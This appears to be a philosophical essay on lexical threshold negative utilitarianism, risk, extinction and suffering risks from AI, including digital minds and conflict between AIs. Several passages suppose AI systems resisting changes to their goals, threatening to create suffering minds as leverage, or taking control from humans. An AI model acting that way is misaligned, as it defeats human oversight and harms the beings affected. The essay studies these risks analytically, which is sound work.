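Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, argues that every way of extending lexical priority to uncertain cases is unattractive. If any chance of the greater evil takes priority, as in the ranking by expected tortured lives, the theory becomes absurdly demanding. If only a certainty takes priority, the theory is irrelevant, because almost nothing is certain. The remaining option is to set a risk limit, above which no amount of happiness justifies the risk and below which enough happiness does.

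Suppose the limit on the risk of torture is one in a million. We may then choose a project that will create a billion blissful lives and carries a 0.9-in-a-million risk of one tortured life. An unrelated project with the same risk and benefit is also acceptable, whether or not we choose the first. But the two together carry a risk of about 1.8 in a million, so we may not choose both. Huemer thinks this violates an obvious principle, that two independently acceptable actions are acceptable together.

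One response is that the first project uses up most of the permitted risk, so the second is no longer acceptable. Huemer tests this on criminal trials, supposing an absolute ban on punishing the innocent with a similar risk limit. Even if courts convicted only when the chance of innocence was a thousandth of the limit, they would exceed the limit soon after a thousand convictions, and a large society could hardly punish anyone. If each jury counted only the risks its own members had taken, the evidence needed to convict a defendant would depend on which jurors she got. The threshold creates a similar problem for having children, because any child might live a tortured life. Whether a couple could have a child would depend on how many other people had already done so.

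We could also limit the risk to each person. Suppose nobody may face more than a 10% risk of torture, whatever the benefits. Huemer compares an action that has a 10.1% chance of getting one person tortured with another that picks one of ten groups of a million people at random and tortures everyone in it. Each person in the ten groups faces exactly a 10% risk, so the rule forbids the first action but allows the second, which is certain to torture a million people.

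Huemer's solution is to give up lexical priority. If an evil has finite weight, we can multiply that weight by the evil's probability, and all three problems disappear. His argument doesn't refute a believer in lexical priority who is willing to accept a very demanding theory. But it also applies to many people who reject LTNU. Mogensen leaves the argument aside when he assesses LTNU because his own agony premise is lexical too. Anyone who thinks that ten billion tortured lives are worse than any number of barely bad ones also has to decide how to treat a tiny chance of ten billion tortured lives.

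### Ignoring the smallest risks

The most popular fix is to treat very small probabilities as zero. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, calls this "discounting" and lists many writers who use it to make absolutist moral theories workable. Mogensen cites Petra Kosonen on adapting lexical theories to risk. She argued in 2021 that discounting solves a paradox about adding up welfare within one person's life, but Smith cites her later work for objections to discounting.

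Smith's example is a drive to the pharmacy to buy painkillers for a friend's headache. If preventing deaths has lexical priority over preventing headaches, even a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of a fatal accident makes the drive wrong. If we may ignore chances below one in fifty million, the headache can affect the decision again. Ignoring such small chances also removes the ice-cream problem and MacAskill's problem.

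The drawback is that whether a risk is small depends on how we describe it. To adapt another of Smith's examples, suppose a pile contains a hundred million pills, ten of them lethal and the rest painkillers. You can't tell the pills apart, and you want to give one to your friend. The chance of a lethal pill is one in ten million, which is too high to ignore. But the chance of picking any particular lethal pill is one in a hundred million. If we treat the ten possible poisonings as separate outcomes, we can ignore each of them, and handing over a pill seems safe.

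We might group outcomes that are equally bad, so that the ten poisonings count as one. But if the first lethal pill would kill one person, the second two people, the third three, and so on, the outcomes would no longer be equally bad and we would have to separate them again. Putting more lives at stake would then make it acceptable to hand over a pill. Dividing outcomes as finely as possible doesn't work either, because the chance of picking any particular painkiller is also one in a hundred million, so we would ignore every outcome and have nothing left to compare.

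The same problem is much worse for vast futures. If each of 10^28 people has a one in 10^18 chance of a tortured life, we could ignore the risk to each of them, yet we should expect ten billion victims. The chance that *somebody* lives a tortured life is almost 100%, so if we consider that chance instead, the threshold takes priority again. Discounting therefore gives a believer the answer she wants about ice cream, but whether she should care about the torture in a vast future depends on whether she considers the risk to each person or the risk that anyone is tortured.

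Smith proposes ignoring *abnormal* outcomes rather than improbable ones. An outcome is abnormal if it would need a special explanation. A fatal accident on a short drive with a sober driver and a sound car would be abnormal. Dividing an outcome into more specific ones doesn't make it more abnormal. If you pick a pill at random, picking a lethal one needs no special explanation, and neither does picking that particular one, so we can't ignore the risk by dividing it up.

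This seems the most promising version for a believer in the threshold. Torture resulting from choosing chocolate would be bizarre, so she could ignore that risk, but torture somewhere in a vast future would be unsurprising given human history. However, whether an outcome is abnormal has little to do with how improbable it is. If one pill in a trillion trillion trillion were lethal, drawing it at random would still need no special explanation, and the believer could not ignore the risk. So if MacAskill's tiny chance came from a fair lottery, avoiding it would still take priority over a trillion blissful lives.

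### Priority only above some probability

*Axiological Absolutism and Risk* (Lazar and Lee-Stronach 2019) defends moral absolutism with orthodox expected utility theory, which has no separate rule for small risks. Smith explains how this can work. Suppose extra headaches count for less and less, like the specks of dust in one reply to the continuum objection, so that no number of them is as bad as a death. Enough headaches can still be worse than a small chance of a death.

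We can apply the same idea to torture with a scoring rule that subtracts three points for each tortured life and limits the total value of everything else to one point. If nobody else exists, no amount of happiness justifies a risk of torture above one in three, but enough happiness justifies any smaller risk. So happiness affects decisions again, and we don't have to ignore any outcome.

This rule also avoids Huemer's paradox, because the first project reduces how much value the second can add. As before, adding 9 units of happiness to an empty world justifies a risk of up to 30%, but an identical second project justifies a risk of only about 1.6%. The second group would be just as happy as the first, but their happiness would count for far less. Smith regards this unequal weighting of different people's wellbeing as the main drawback of the approach.

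The drawback matters most in a vast future, where the repair stops working. Suppose that 10^28 people with welfare of +100 already exist. Adding another trillion lives at +100 would raise the score by about 10^−46. MacAskill's one-in-10^36 chance of a tortured life would lower it by 3 × 10^−36, which is thirty billion times as much. So someone who uses this rule to avoid MacAskill's conclusion in an empty world still has to accept it when that many happy people already exist.

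### Bergman accepts the conclusion

Bergman doesn't adopt any of these repairs. He thinks we ought to pursue any reduction in the probability of extreme suffering, however small, and says he reached this view only after trying to talk himself out of it. His main reason is the same matching of risks with certainties that made Vinding's version equivalent to MacAskill's. He admits some discomfort but attributes it to the brain's tendency to round astronomically small probabilities to zero.

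He also suggests that under some theories of physics, every possible outcome happens in some branch of reality, so even a tiny probability corresponds to actual suffering. But on those theories, every option leads to torture in some branch. The options differ in the proportion of branches that contain torture, so the question of how much a tiny proportion should matter remains.

Bergman can consistently accept the conclusion, and doing so avoids the arbitrary descriptions and the unequal value of lives that the repairs bring. But he then has to accept that happiness and ordinary suffering should almost never affect our decisions. This weakens one of the threshold's attractions, since people who prefer LTNU to views on which only suffering matters often do so because it lets ordinary joys and pains matter.

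### Does the view favour extinction?

If every populated future carries some risk of extreme suffering, LTNU ranks an empty future first. Smart raised a similar objection in 1958 to the view that only suffering counts, and Mogensen reports that many treat it as decisive. Because it is virtually certain that somebody will eventually live a tortured life, LTNU seems to imply that it would be better if nobody new ever existed. Mogensen, citing Roger Crisp's "Would extinction be so bad?" (2021), considers this the greatest drawback of accepting LTNU. The blog essay *Against Lexical Suffering Focused Utilitarianism* reaches the same conclusion from the weaker premise that there is always a chance of extreme suffering.

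Mogensen's first reply relies on setting the threshold so low that perhaps no life will ever cross it. He concedes that versions like this may be theoretical curiosities. They also don't help someone who accepts the view and ranks futures by the expected number of tortured lives. Wherever the threshold lies, that number is zero for an empty future and slightly above zero for any populated one. In a note, Mogensen says we must be uncertain enough that extinction doesn't come out as desirable on the right way of extending LTNU to risk, "whatever exactly that is". So the reply depends on a way of handling risk that avoids this result, such as discounting.

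Discounting small probabilities achieves little, because the threshold would still have to be extraordinarily low. Suppose we may ignore any probability below one in a million. The chance of even one tortured life among 10^28 people is that small only if each person's risk is below one in 10^34. LTNU would then have to accept that enough happiness can offset even the worst lives in human history, since lives like those are certainly more likely than that. The weaker version, with m at ten billion, leaves more room but still requires a risk below about one in 10^18 per person.

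His other reply, that a ranking of outcomes doesn't imply what we ought to do, is much stronger. Someone who accepts LTNU can still hold that killing people is wrong whatever the future contains, and that we have independent reasons to preserve humanity.

Those who, like Bergman, judge actions by their consequences alone can't give this reply. It also answers only part of the objection. Suppose humanity dies out peacefully because everyone freely decides not to have children. Nobody is killed, and perhaps nobody does anything wrong, but LTNU implies that this outcome is better than a future of 10^28 wonderful lives and one terrible one. Mogensen expects many readers to find that unacceptable too, so he looks for a premise to reject.

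Knutsson argues that rival utilitarian views face a parallel charge. Ord, who is sympathetic to ordinary utilitarianism, uses the world-destruction argument against negative utilitarianism. But Knutsson quotes the philosopher Dale Jamieson on the Replacement Argument, which purports to show that a total utilitarian can't object to painlessly killing everyone if equally happy people replace them. If the replacements were happier, the outcome would be better on the total view. Knutsson thinks negative utilitarians can use the same answers that other utilitarians give to such objections. Bergman adds that ordinary utilitarianism also favours ending the world if its future contains more suffering than happiness. He also imagines a choice between the painless end of all sentient life and a thousand people being tortured forever with no happiness anywhere. Nearly everyone would prefer the painless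 end, so a theory isn't absurd merely because it favours extinction in some circumstances.

These comparisons show that the objection isn't a special problem for views that give priority to suffering, but they don't show that it is equally serious for every view. The total view favours destroying humanity only if someone can supply happier replacements or if the future would be bad on balance, whereas LTNU ranks extinction above a future that is wonderful for all but one person in 10^28. Knutsson's reply also doesn't answer a critic who rejects both theories because she thinks people have a right not to be killed.

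Writers who accept the threshold usually say that it gives nobody a reason for violence. Bergman's main reason is that nobody can bring about a future without suffering. If humans died out, wild animals would remain, and if all life on Earth ended, life might arise again. There may also be sentient beings elsewhere. The empty future is therefore not a real option, and the ranking depends on whether there would be more extreme suffering with humanity or without it. Humans cause a great deal of it, but they may also be the only beings who could deliberately prevent it on a large scale.

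Bergman admits that the point is suspiciously convenient, though he believes it is true. The point blocks the inference from "every populated future falls under the veto" to "extinction would be best", since that inference assumes an alternative we don't have. But it also makes the verdict depend on a very uncertain estimate. If there would be slightly less extreme suffering without humanity, the ranking would favour a world without us, however much happiness was lost.

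Some of Bergman's other reasons concern the risk of acting on such an estimate. An irreversible step needs much stronger support than an ordinary one, especially when a single person or small group could take it. If ten people independently consider such a step, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that it would be beneficial, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 65%. This is an example of the unilateralist's curse, in which the most mistaken person decides for everyone. Bergman concludes that nobody should act alone in such a case, and that broad agreement among thoughtful people should come first.

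He also values cooperation with people who hold other moral views, including "moral trade", in which each side gives up something that matters more to the other. Believers have good reason to cooperate even if they care only about extreme suffering. Violence would immediately cause some extreme suffering, would very probably fail, and would make other people less willing to help prevent torture. Since most people want both a good future and less torture, believers can achieve far more by working with them.

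Bergman's appeal to moral uncertainty is harder to combine with the ranking. He isn't certain that LTNU is true and thinks he may have missed some moral rules. But if someone weighs each theory by how likely she thinks it is, and still gives priority to any chance of extreme suffering, even a small probability that LTNU is true will outweigh everything else. For her uncertainty to limit what she does, she needs another method, such as imagining a parliament in which each theory gets votes in proportion to its plausibility.

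Mayerfeld and Wolf have a simpler answer, since they accept moral values that forbid destroying the world however outcomes are ranked. Bergman wants to work out the correct ethical theory first and then add safeguards based on caution, cooperation and consensus. The safeguards are sensible, but they come from outside the theory, and someone who accepted only the ranking would have no principled reason to keep them if her estimates changed.

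## What does the view change about priorities for suffering risks from AI?

Someone who accepts the threshold and rules out violence still has to decide what to work on. Many who give priority to suffering work on reducing suffering risks, or s-risks. DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, on the Center on Long-Term Risk's website, quotes a definition of these as risks of events that cause suffering "in cosmically significant amounts". That would be far more suffering than there has ever been, even counting factory farming.

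The definition of an s-risk is about scale, whereas the lexical threshold is about severity. Under LTNU, no amount of happiness can outweigh even one tortured life, but one such life would not count as an s-risk. If 10^20 minds were always slightly uncomfortable, that might meet the definition, though none of them would be past the threshold. DiGiovanni mostly has intense suffering in mind, so his scenarios tend to involve both scale and severity.

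### How AI could cause extreme suffering

*A typology of s-risks* (Baumann, 2018) distinguishes suffering that is a by-product of something people want, suffering that someone causes deliberately, and suffering that arises naturally. Advanced AI could make the first two kinds much larger. We can copy software, so AI systems can work on a scale that people can't. An AI with fixed goals also has a reason to stop anyone from changing them, so a future shaped by bad goals could last a very long time.

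Suffering as a by-product is a worry if some AI systems turn out to be digital minds, meaning they have experiences. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine that people own such beings and do whatever they like with them, as they do with software today. DiGiovanni compares this to slavery, which caused immense suffering mainly because slaveholders wanted cheap labour and gave the victims little moral consideration. He doesn't know how hard it would be to design digital workers that suffer little or not at all. If it is easy, this s-risk is unlikely, but if it is expensive, some owners may not bother. Researchers might also run detailed simulations of evolution in which generations of creatures suffer, and leave the suffering in because removing it would make the results less accurate.

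Deliberate harm could come from cruel people with vast power. Psychologists have found that sadism, psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism tend to go together, so people who enjoy causing pain may also be unusually manipulative and keen on power. A dictator with these traits and advanced technology could go on hurting people indefinitely if no one could overthrow them. Others might cause extreme suffering because they think their victims deserve it.

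AI systems could also cause suffering as a tactic. Suppose two powerful AIs want the same resources, and one threatens to create a billion minds in agony unless the other, which cares about suffering, gives way. The first AI doesn't want anyone to suffer, and carrying out the threat would leave both worse off. But if it never carries out its threats, others have no reason to give in. DiGiovanni thinks the familiar explanations of why rational people go to war would apply here too. According to a reply in the EA Forum thread *Are there cause prioritization estimates for s-risks?*, researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk consider conflict between advanced AIs the most worrying s-risk.

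Another possibility is a "near miss", where developers almost succeed in giving an AI good values. Most goals have nothing to do with suffering, so an AI with a random goal would be unlikely to try to increase it. But if an AI is trained to reduce suffering, a small mistake could make it increase suffering instead. OpenAI once meant to train a language model to avoid text that people rated badly, but a bug made the model produce as much of it as possible.

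### Can AI systems suffer?

Several of these scenarios depend on whether computers can have experiences. For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 experts, including philosophers, forecasters and AI researchers. The median estimate was a 90% chance that digital minds are possible in principle. The experts gave a 20% chance that someone would create one by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100. They considered only minds with at least roughly a human's capacity for welfare. Caviola and Saad warn that the sample probably overrepresented people who find digital minds plausible or important.

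The larger survey in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) found something similar. AI researchers' median probability that AI systems had experiences in 2024 was 1%, rising to 25% by 2034 and 70% by 2100. The public's medians were 5%, 30% and 60%. The researchers' mean for 2024 was higher than their median, at about 12%, because some of them gave much higher numbers.

Scepticism about present systems remains common. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) describes digital minds as still largely hypothetical, and argues that today's systems could matter morally only if most mainstream theories are wrong or the systems meet those theories' requirements in some non-obvious way. *Artificial Persons* (2026) cites Leonard Dung's argument that AI suffering is a serious near-term risk, alongside sceptics who deny that systems with present architectures are likely to become sentient.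 The paper itself argues that AI systems could have moral standing even if they never experience anything. Even if this is true, a system without experiences can't be tortured, so the argument is irrelevant to the threshold.

According to *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), Metzinger lists four conditions that a system must meet before it can suffer, and consciousness is only one of them. If engineers could reliably prevent any one of the four, they would eliminate the risk. Even a system that met all four might suffer only mildly. The survey figures are therefore closer to an upper limit on the probability of extreme digital suffering than to an estimate of it.

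Even a small probability of AI suffering is worrying because the scale could be so large. The experts surveyed by Caviola and Saad thought that, if the first digital mind is a machine-learning system created by 2040, digital minds could together have as much capacity for welfare as a billion humans within five years. The essay *Digital Minds: Importance and Key Research Questions* adds that electronic circuits are so fast that a digital mind might go through many lifetimes of experience in a few hours. An engineer who left a badly designed program running over lunch could, in principle, cause a lifetime of torture.

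One participant in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, was more than 99.999% sure that there is no risk to AI welfare, but also considered a one-in-a-million case in which AI systems suffer many orders of magnitude more than all factory-farmed animals ever have. If they suffered a million times more, the expected suffering would be as bad as all factory farming so far. Someone who holds the total view would do the same calculation, so it doesn't require a lexical threshold. The result depends entirely on the probability and the amount of suffering, and nobody has measured either.

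### How likely are suffering risks?

A commenter in the EA Forum thread knew of no public estimates for s-risks as a whole. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Non-Negligible* argues that we can't calculate a precise probability but shouldn't treat it as low enough to ignore. S-risks could come about in many ways, from familiar causes such as cruelty, indifference and nature. Even if digital minds are impossible, there could be factory farming on other planets or a permanent dictatorship.

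For example, five routes with a 1% chance each would give a total chance of about 4.9% if they were independent, but they probably aren't. Widespread concern for all sentient beings would make most of them less likely at once, and one badly designed AI could open several. The total could then be closer to 1% than to 5%. The argument also shows only that the total is higher than the chance of any one route, not that any route has a chance as high as 1%.

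DiGiovanni thinks the worst s-risks are much less likely than human extinction, since we have no direct evidence of them and most agents have little reason to want suffering. He still thinks they may be worth working on, partly because few people are working on them.

### Four projects and three ways to rank them

To see what the threshold adds, we can return to the future with 10^28 people at +100 and a million tortured lives at −1,000,000. Suppose we can fund one of four projects, each with a one-in-a-million chance of success:

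- The extinction project would make this future happen instead of human extinction.
- The improvement project would raise every happy life from +100 to +110.
- The discomfort project would prevent 10^20 barely bad lives at −1 each, which would otherwise exist as well.
- The torture project would prevent ten of the tortured lives.

An evaluator who holds the total view ranks suffering risks from AI by their expected effect on total welfare. A second gives all suffering a trillion times as much weight as happiness. A third accepts the lexical view and ranks the risks first by the expected number of tortured lives.

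| Project | Expected gain on the total view | Total view | Trillionfold weight | Lexical ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 10^24 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Improvement | 10^23 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Discomfort | 10^14 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Torture | 10 | 4 | 4 | 1 |

The trillionfold weight raises the discomfort project's gain to 10^26, which moves it to the top. The torture project's gain rises only to 10^13, so it stays last. Even a strongly suffering-focused evaluator can therefore agree with the total view that preventing ten tortured lives is the least important of the four projects.

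The lexical ranking reverses this. The torture project comes first because it reduces the expected number of tortured lives by one in 100,000, while the improvement and discomfort projects don't reduce it at all. Since those two tie on torture, the believer in the threshold ranks them as the total view does, putting happier lives ahead of less discomfort. When torture isn't involved, she cares more about happiness than the second evaluator does.

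Her verdict on the extinction project is the least secure. The project ranks last because humanity's survival adds one tortured life in expectation, but this assumes that no one would be tortured if humanity died out, which Bergman doubted. The Center for Reducing Suffering likewise argues that, once we count suffering caused by alien civilisations, humanity's influence on s-risks could be very good as well as very bad. If our descendants would prevent more than a million tortured lives elsewhere, the extinction project would rank first in the lexical ordering.

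### When the rankings agree

The torture project does badly on the total view only because it would help so few people. If it had the same chance of preventing an s-risk with 10^26 tortured lives, its expected gain on the total view would be 10^26, a hundred times that of the extinction project, and all three evaluators would rank it first. With 10^24 tortured lives, the two projects would be equally valuable on the total view. If the s-risk project were a hundred times less likely to succeed, they would be equal at 10^26 tortured lives.

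People who hold the total view can agree about ethics and still disagree about how much suffering risks matter. Someone who thinks astronomical torture is only slightly less likely than extinction has a strong reason to work on preventing it, while someone who thinks it is a trillion times less likely may not. This estimate matters less to someone who accepts a lexical threshold, because they don't have to weigh the suffering against all the happiness that survival might bring.

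Someone who holds this view will still want to work on the largest s-risks. A one-in-a-thousand chance of 10^24 tortured lives adds 10^21 to the expected number, so it matters far more to her than a million certain ones. In practice, her priorities overlap a good deal with those of anyone who thinks the worst outcomes are reasonably likely. They disagree mostly about how much small pockets of torture in good futures matter, and how much happiness to give up to avoid them.

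DiGiovanni doubts that aligning AI systems with human intentions reliably reduces s-risks. Alignment could stop an uncontrolled AI from wiping us out, running many suffering computations or starting destructive conflicts. But people might use an obedient AI to spread life without caring whether it suffers, and a dictator could use one to hurt his enemies. Imperfect progress on alignment could also make near misses more likely. He thinks that research on helping AI systems cooperate and avoid destructive conflict is more robust, and it is even more neglected than alignment. Someone who holds the total view could also support this research, though they might put more money into alignment.

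A moratorium on creating digital minds is more divisive. According to *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026), Metzinger wants to pause research that risks creating artificial consciousness, until at least 2050. Caviola and Saad's experts had mixed opinions on a moratorium until 2040, but leaned slightly in favour. A moratorium would give us time to prepare, but it might also delay the first digital minds until more was at stake.

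The experts also disagreed about whether digital minds would have good lives overall, though on average they leaned slightly towards yes. If digital minds would have good lives overall, someone who holds the total view has to count the loss of those lives against the moratorium. Someone who accepts the lexical ranking would accept that loss if the moratorium prevents any torture. She wants to know how many digital minds would have terrible lives, and she can't work that out from an estimate of their net welfare.

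### Ten tortured minds or 10^20 uncomfortable ones

A company might discover two flaws in its digital minds and have time to fix only one. The first makes 10^20 minds slightly uncomfortable all the time, giving each a life at −1. The second causes ten other minds to be tortured, giving each a life at −1,000,000.

On the total view, the discomfort adds up to −10^20 and the torture to −10^7, so the discomfort is ten trillion times as bad. Multiplying all suffering by some factor doesn't change this ratio, because the factor applies to both the discomfort and the torture. A view that counts only suffering gives the same result if it adds suffering up in the ordinary way.

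We could give more weight to worse suffering, as in the earlier illustration of Mayerfeld's view. If the badness of a life grows with the square of its distance below zero, each tortured life counts for as much as 10^12 uncomfortable ones, and the ten together count for 10^13, still far fewer than 10^20. Cubing the distance gives 10^19, which is also too few. Raising it to the fourth power gives 10^25, so the torture is worse. But even then, the company should fix the discomfort instead if it affects 10^26 minds.

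On the lexical view, the company should help the ten, however many uncomfortable minds there are. Most other views that give priority to suffering differ on this point. I find the lexical view easier to accept here than in the comparisons with happiness, because none of the 10^20 minds has a complaint nearly as strong as those of the ten. But anyone persuaded by the sequence of slightly cooler baths will think that such a huge number of weaker complaints must eventually count for more.

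In a real case, though, the company wouldn't know how bad either flaw felt. Vinding (2022), in *Lexical priority to extreme suffering*, points out that we often can't tell from the outside who is suffering extremely. Severe depression may not look very bad, and patients who wake up in agony during surgery can seem unconscious. It is harder to tell with birds, fish and insects, and harder still with new kinds of minds.

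He gives an example in which we can help either a billion small animals, each with a 10% chance of being capable of extreme suffering, or a million larger ones, each with a 51% chance. The expected number capable of it is 100 million among the small animals and 510,000 among the larger ones. If the capable animals in both groups experience it equally often, we should help the small animals, although each of them probably can't suffer extremely.

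The same reasoning applies to the company. Suppose there is a one-in-10^19 chance that the flaw that seems to cause discomfort really causes torture. In expectation, ten of the 10^20 minds would then be past the threshold, as many as the other flaw affects. Nobody could be sure enough about a digital mind's experiences to put the chance that low, so a believer in the threshold who follows expected numbers should fix the flaw that affects 10^20 minds after all.

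Vinding concludes that lexical views can resemble other views in practice. They are still not moderate, because the discomfort of the 10^20 minds plays almost no part in the decision. By the same reasoning, someone who holds a lexical view should concentrate on the largest population that might conceivably be in agony. The probabilities for digital minds are extremely unreliable, and Vinding accepts that calculations like this can go badly wrong in such cases. He would supplement them with other rules.

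We also have to decide what counts as one digital life. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention digital beings that exist only to perform one task before someone shuts them down. Suppose a program spends ten minutes in agony each time it runs, and its owner runs it a billion times. If each run is a separate life, each may be only barely bad, like other very short lives. If all the runs belong to one being, that being is tortured for about 19,000 years. Mogensen's threshold applies to whole lives, so whether the same computations cross it could depend on how we count them. A threshold for periods of experience would avoid some of this problem, as long as ten minutes of agony is enough to cross it.

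### Extreme suffering today

The view applies to suffering today as well as to AI and the far future. Vinding's *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics* describes some of the largest current problems. About 200 million people put their lives in the worst category in the 2017 World Happiness Report. Humans kill more than a trillion fish a year. Tens of billions of chickens and turkeys live on factory farms, and some of these birds are boiled alive during processing. According to DiGiovanni, about 70 billion land animals were killed for meat each year by 2020, up from 10 billion in 1970.

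Not all of these lives are past the threshold. Someone who rates her life zero out of ten may be desperately poor or lonely without being in anything like constant torment. But if even one in a thousand of the 70 billion land animals had a tortured life, there would be 70 million new victims every year.

Whether a believer in the threshold should help animals or work on s-risks depends on how many tortured lives each would prevent in expectation. Suppose she could spare a thousand animals a tortured life for certain, or reduce the probability of an s-risk with 10^15 victims by one in a billion. The s-risk work would prevent a million tortured lives in expectation, so it would be a thousand times better. But she would have good evidence that she could spare the thousand animals, while the one in a billion would be a guess. She might not know whether her work made the s-risk more or less likely.

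DiGiovanni takes this problem, which philosophers call cluelessness, seriously. He suggests concentrating on events that could lock in a bad situation for a very long time, such as handing power to an AI whose goals no one can change. We would then only need to predict the next few decades. Another option is to leave future people better able to prevent s-risks, since they will know more about them. Anyone who doubts that we can reliably predict the effects of such efforts has a reason to help the victims who exist now, and the threshold makes that reason stronger.

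The view allows people to work on different problems. Huemer objected that lexical priority would commit us to an implausibly narrow range of actions. Vinding replies that a society would do best to spread its resources across many problems, even if the best use of the next pound is narrow. As more people work on the most urgent problem, extra effort becomes more useful elsewhere. Preventing extreme suffering would take medicine, political reform and a great deal of basic research. Vinding also worries that ignoring mild suffering could make us less sensitive to severe suffering.

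These are good reasons for a society to do many things. They are weaker for an individual, because one person's effort rarely changes which problem is most urgent. They also justify comforting a friend with a headache only as a means to an end, as with the ice cream.

### If you aren't sure the view is true

Most people who take the threshold seriously aren't certain that it exists. Suppose someone gives LTNU and the total view a 50% chance each of being true, and wants to choose whatever has the highest average value across the two theories. To take that average, she has to put both theories on one scale.

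Someone unsure whether to accept the total view or lexical threshold negative utilitarianism (LTNU) could assume that both views give a happy life the same value, say +50. On the total view, a tortured life is then worth −1,000,000. On LTNU, it is worse than any negative number, so its average value, weighted by her credence in each view, is too. LTNU therefore determines her choice whenever her options differ in the risk of torture, even if she thinks it has only a one-in-a-billion chance of being true.

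She could instead assume that the theories agree that a *tortured* life is worth −1,000,000. A happy life is worth +50 on the total view and nothing in comparison with torture on LTNU, so on average it is worth +25. Offsetting a tortured life now takes 40,000 happy lives instead of 20,000. If she is 99% sure of LTNU, a happy life is worth +0.5 on average, and offsetting a tortured life takes two million. In general, if her credence in LTNU is *p*, extreme suffering gets 1/(1 − *p*) times as much weight as on the total view.

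On this second scale, even 99% confidence in LTNU wouldn't make the future with 10^28 happy people and a million tortured ones bad, since that would require a weight of 10^18. So depending on the scale, the same person with the same evidence should either treat almost any risk of torture as decisive or act much as the total view recommends.

It is unclear which scale is right. The two theories agree about every choice between different numbers of happy lives, which suggests using the first scale, but they also agree about every choice between different numbers of tortured lives, which suggests using the second. They disagree only about how to compare happy lives with tortured ones, which is what we need the scale for.

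Moorhouse and MacAskill show that the problem isn't limited to lexical theories, which their framework excludes because it assumes continuity. They consider three utilitarian views. One puts no limit on how good or bad the future can be, another limits both, and the third limits only how good it can be. On the last view, the worst feasible future is 10,000 times as bad as the best is good. They then compare two options:

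| | Near-best future | Common-sense utopia | Extinction | Dystopia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-focused option | 5% | 90% | 5% | 0% |
| Upside-focused option | 70% | 0% | 20% | 10% |

Suppose we give each view equal credence and set the gap in value between extinction and the best future at 1 on all of them. With the example's values, the safety-focused option has an average value of about 0.53 and the upside-focused option about −333. On one of the three views, the 10% risk of dystopia is so bad that this view outweighs the other two in the average.

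Their alternative is to compare the views in pairs. Suffering seems equally bad on the unlimited view and the view that limits only goodness, so the worst future should be worth −10,000 on both. But on the unlimited view, the best future is exactly as good as the worst is bad, so the best must now be worth +10,000. The safety-focused option then averages about 167 and the upside-focused option about 1,667. This reverses the choice, even though the three theories and our confidence in them are unchanged.

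To reverse the ranking again on this second scale, we would need to be about 5.5 times as confident in the view that limits only goodness as in the unlimited view. A third method, which adjusts each view by how much its values typically vary, puts the safety-focused option only slightly ahead. Moorhouse and MacAskill don't draw strong conclusions, but they reject the scale that fixes the gap between extinction and the best future. In the 1920s, astronomers learned that the reachable universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought. On the rejected scale, this discovery would have cut the weight of the unlimited view to less than a billionth of what it had been.

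That objection doesn't settle the choice of scale for LTNU, because the value of a single happy or tortured life doesn't depend on the size of the universe. But the example shows that we can't assume either that a little credence in the threshold makes preventing torture the top priority or that such credence hardly matters.

We could avoid the problem by looking for actions that are good on most plausible theories. DiGiovanni argues that this favours work on s-risks, because nearly everyone agrees that extreme suffering is bad but people disagree a great deal about what makes a future good. MacAskill has argued instead for preventing extinction, because a surviving humanity can keep thinking about ethics and correct its mistakes. DiGiovanni answers that s-risks would often remove that opportunity too. If AI systems took control from us and caused astronomical suffering, there would be no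 wiser humanity able to stop them. This seems right about the worst s-risks, but not about a small pocket of torture in a free society, which people could later discover and end.

The answer also depends on which theories we include. MacAskill claims that, under moral uncertainty, it is good to create anyone whose welfare is above a low positive level. Vinding's *Critique of MacAskill's "Is It Good to Make Happy People?"* objects that his analysis ignores theories on which bad lives matter more than good ones, and that including them could change the result. What Vinding calls the Astronomical Atrocity Problem is the question of whether any good could outweigh the extreme suffering of trillions. Leaving out everyone who answers "no" makes the conclusion more optimistic than it should be, but including them raises the problem of scale again, and their influence could be anywhere from slight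 to total.

Giving each theory a share of one's time and money avoids the need for a common scale. Someone who gives LTNU a 10% chance of being true could devote a tenth of her effort to whatever it recommends. She couldn't call this the best allocation, because "best" means something different under each theory. But a small credence in the threshold would then have a modest effect on her priorities, and her work on preventing conflicts between AI systems, or on keeping sadists out of power, would also be valuable if the total view were true.
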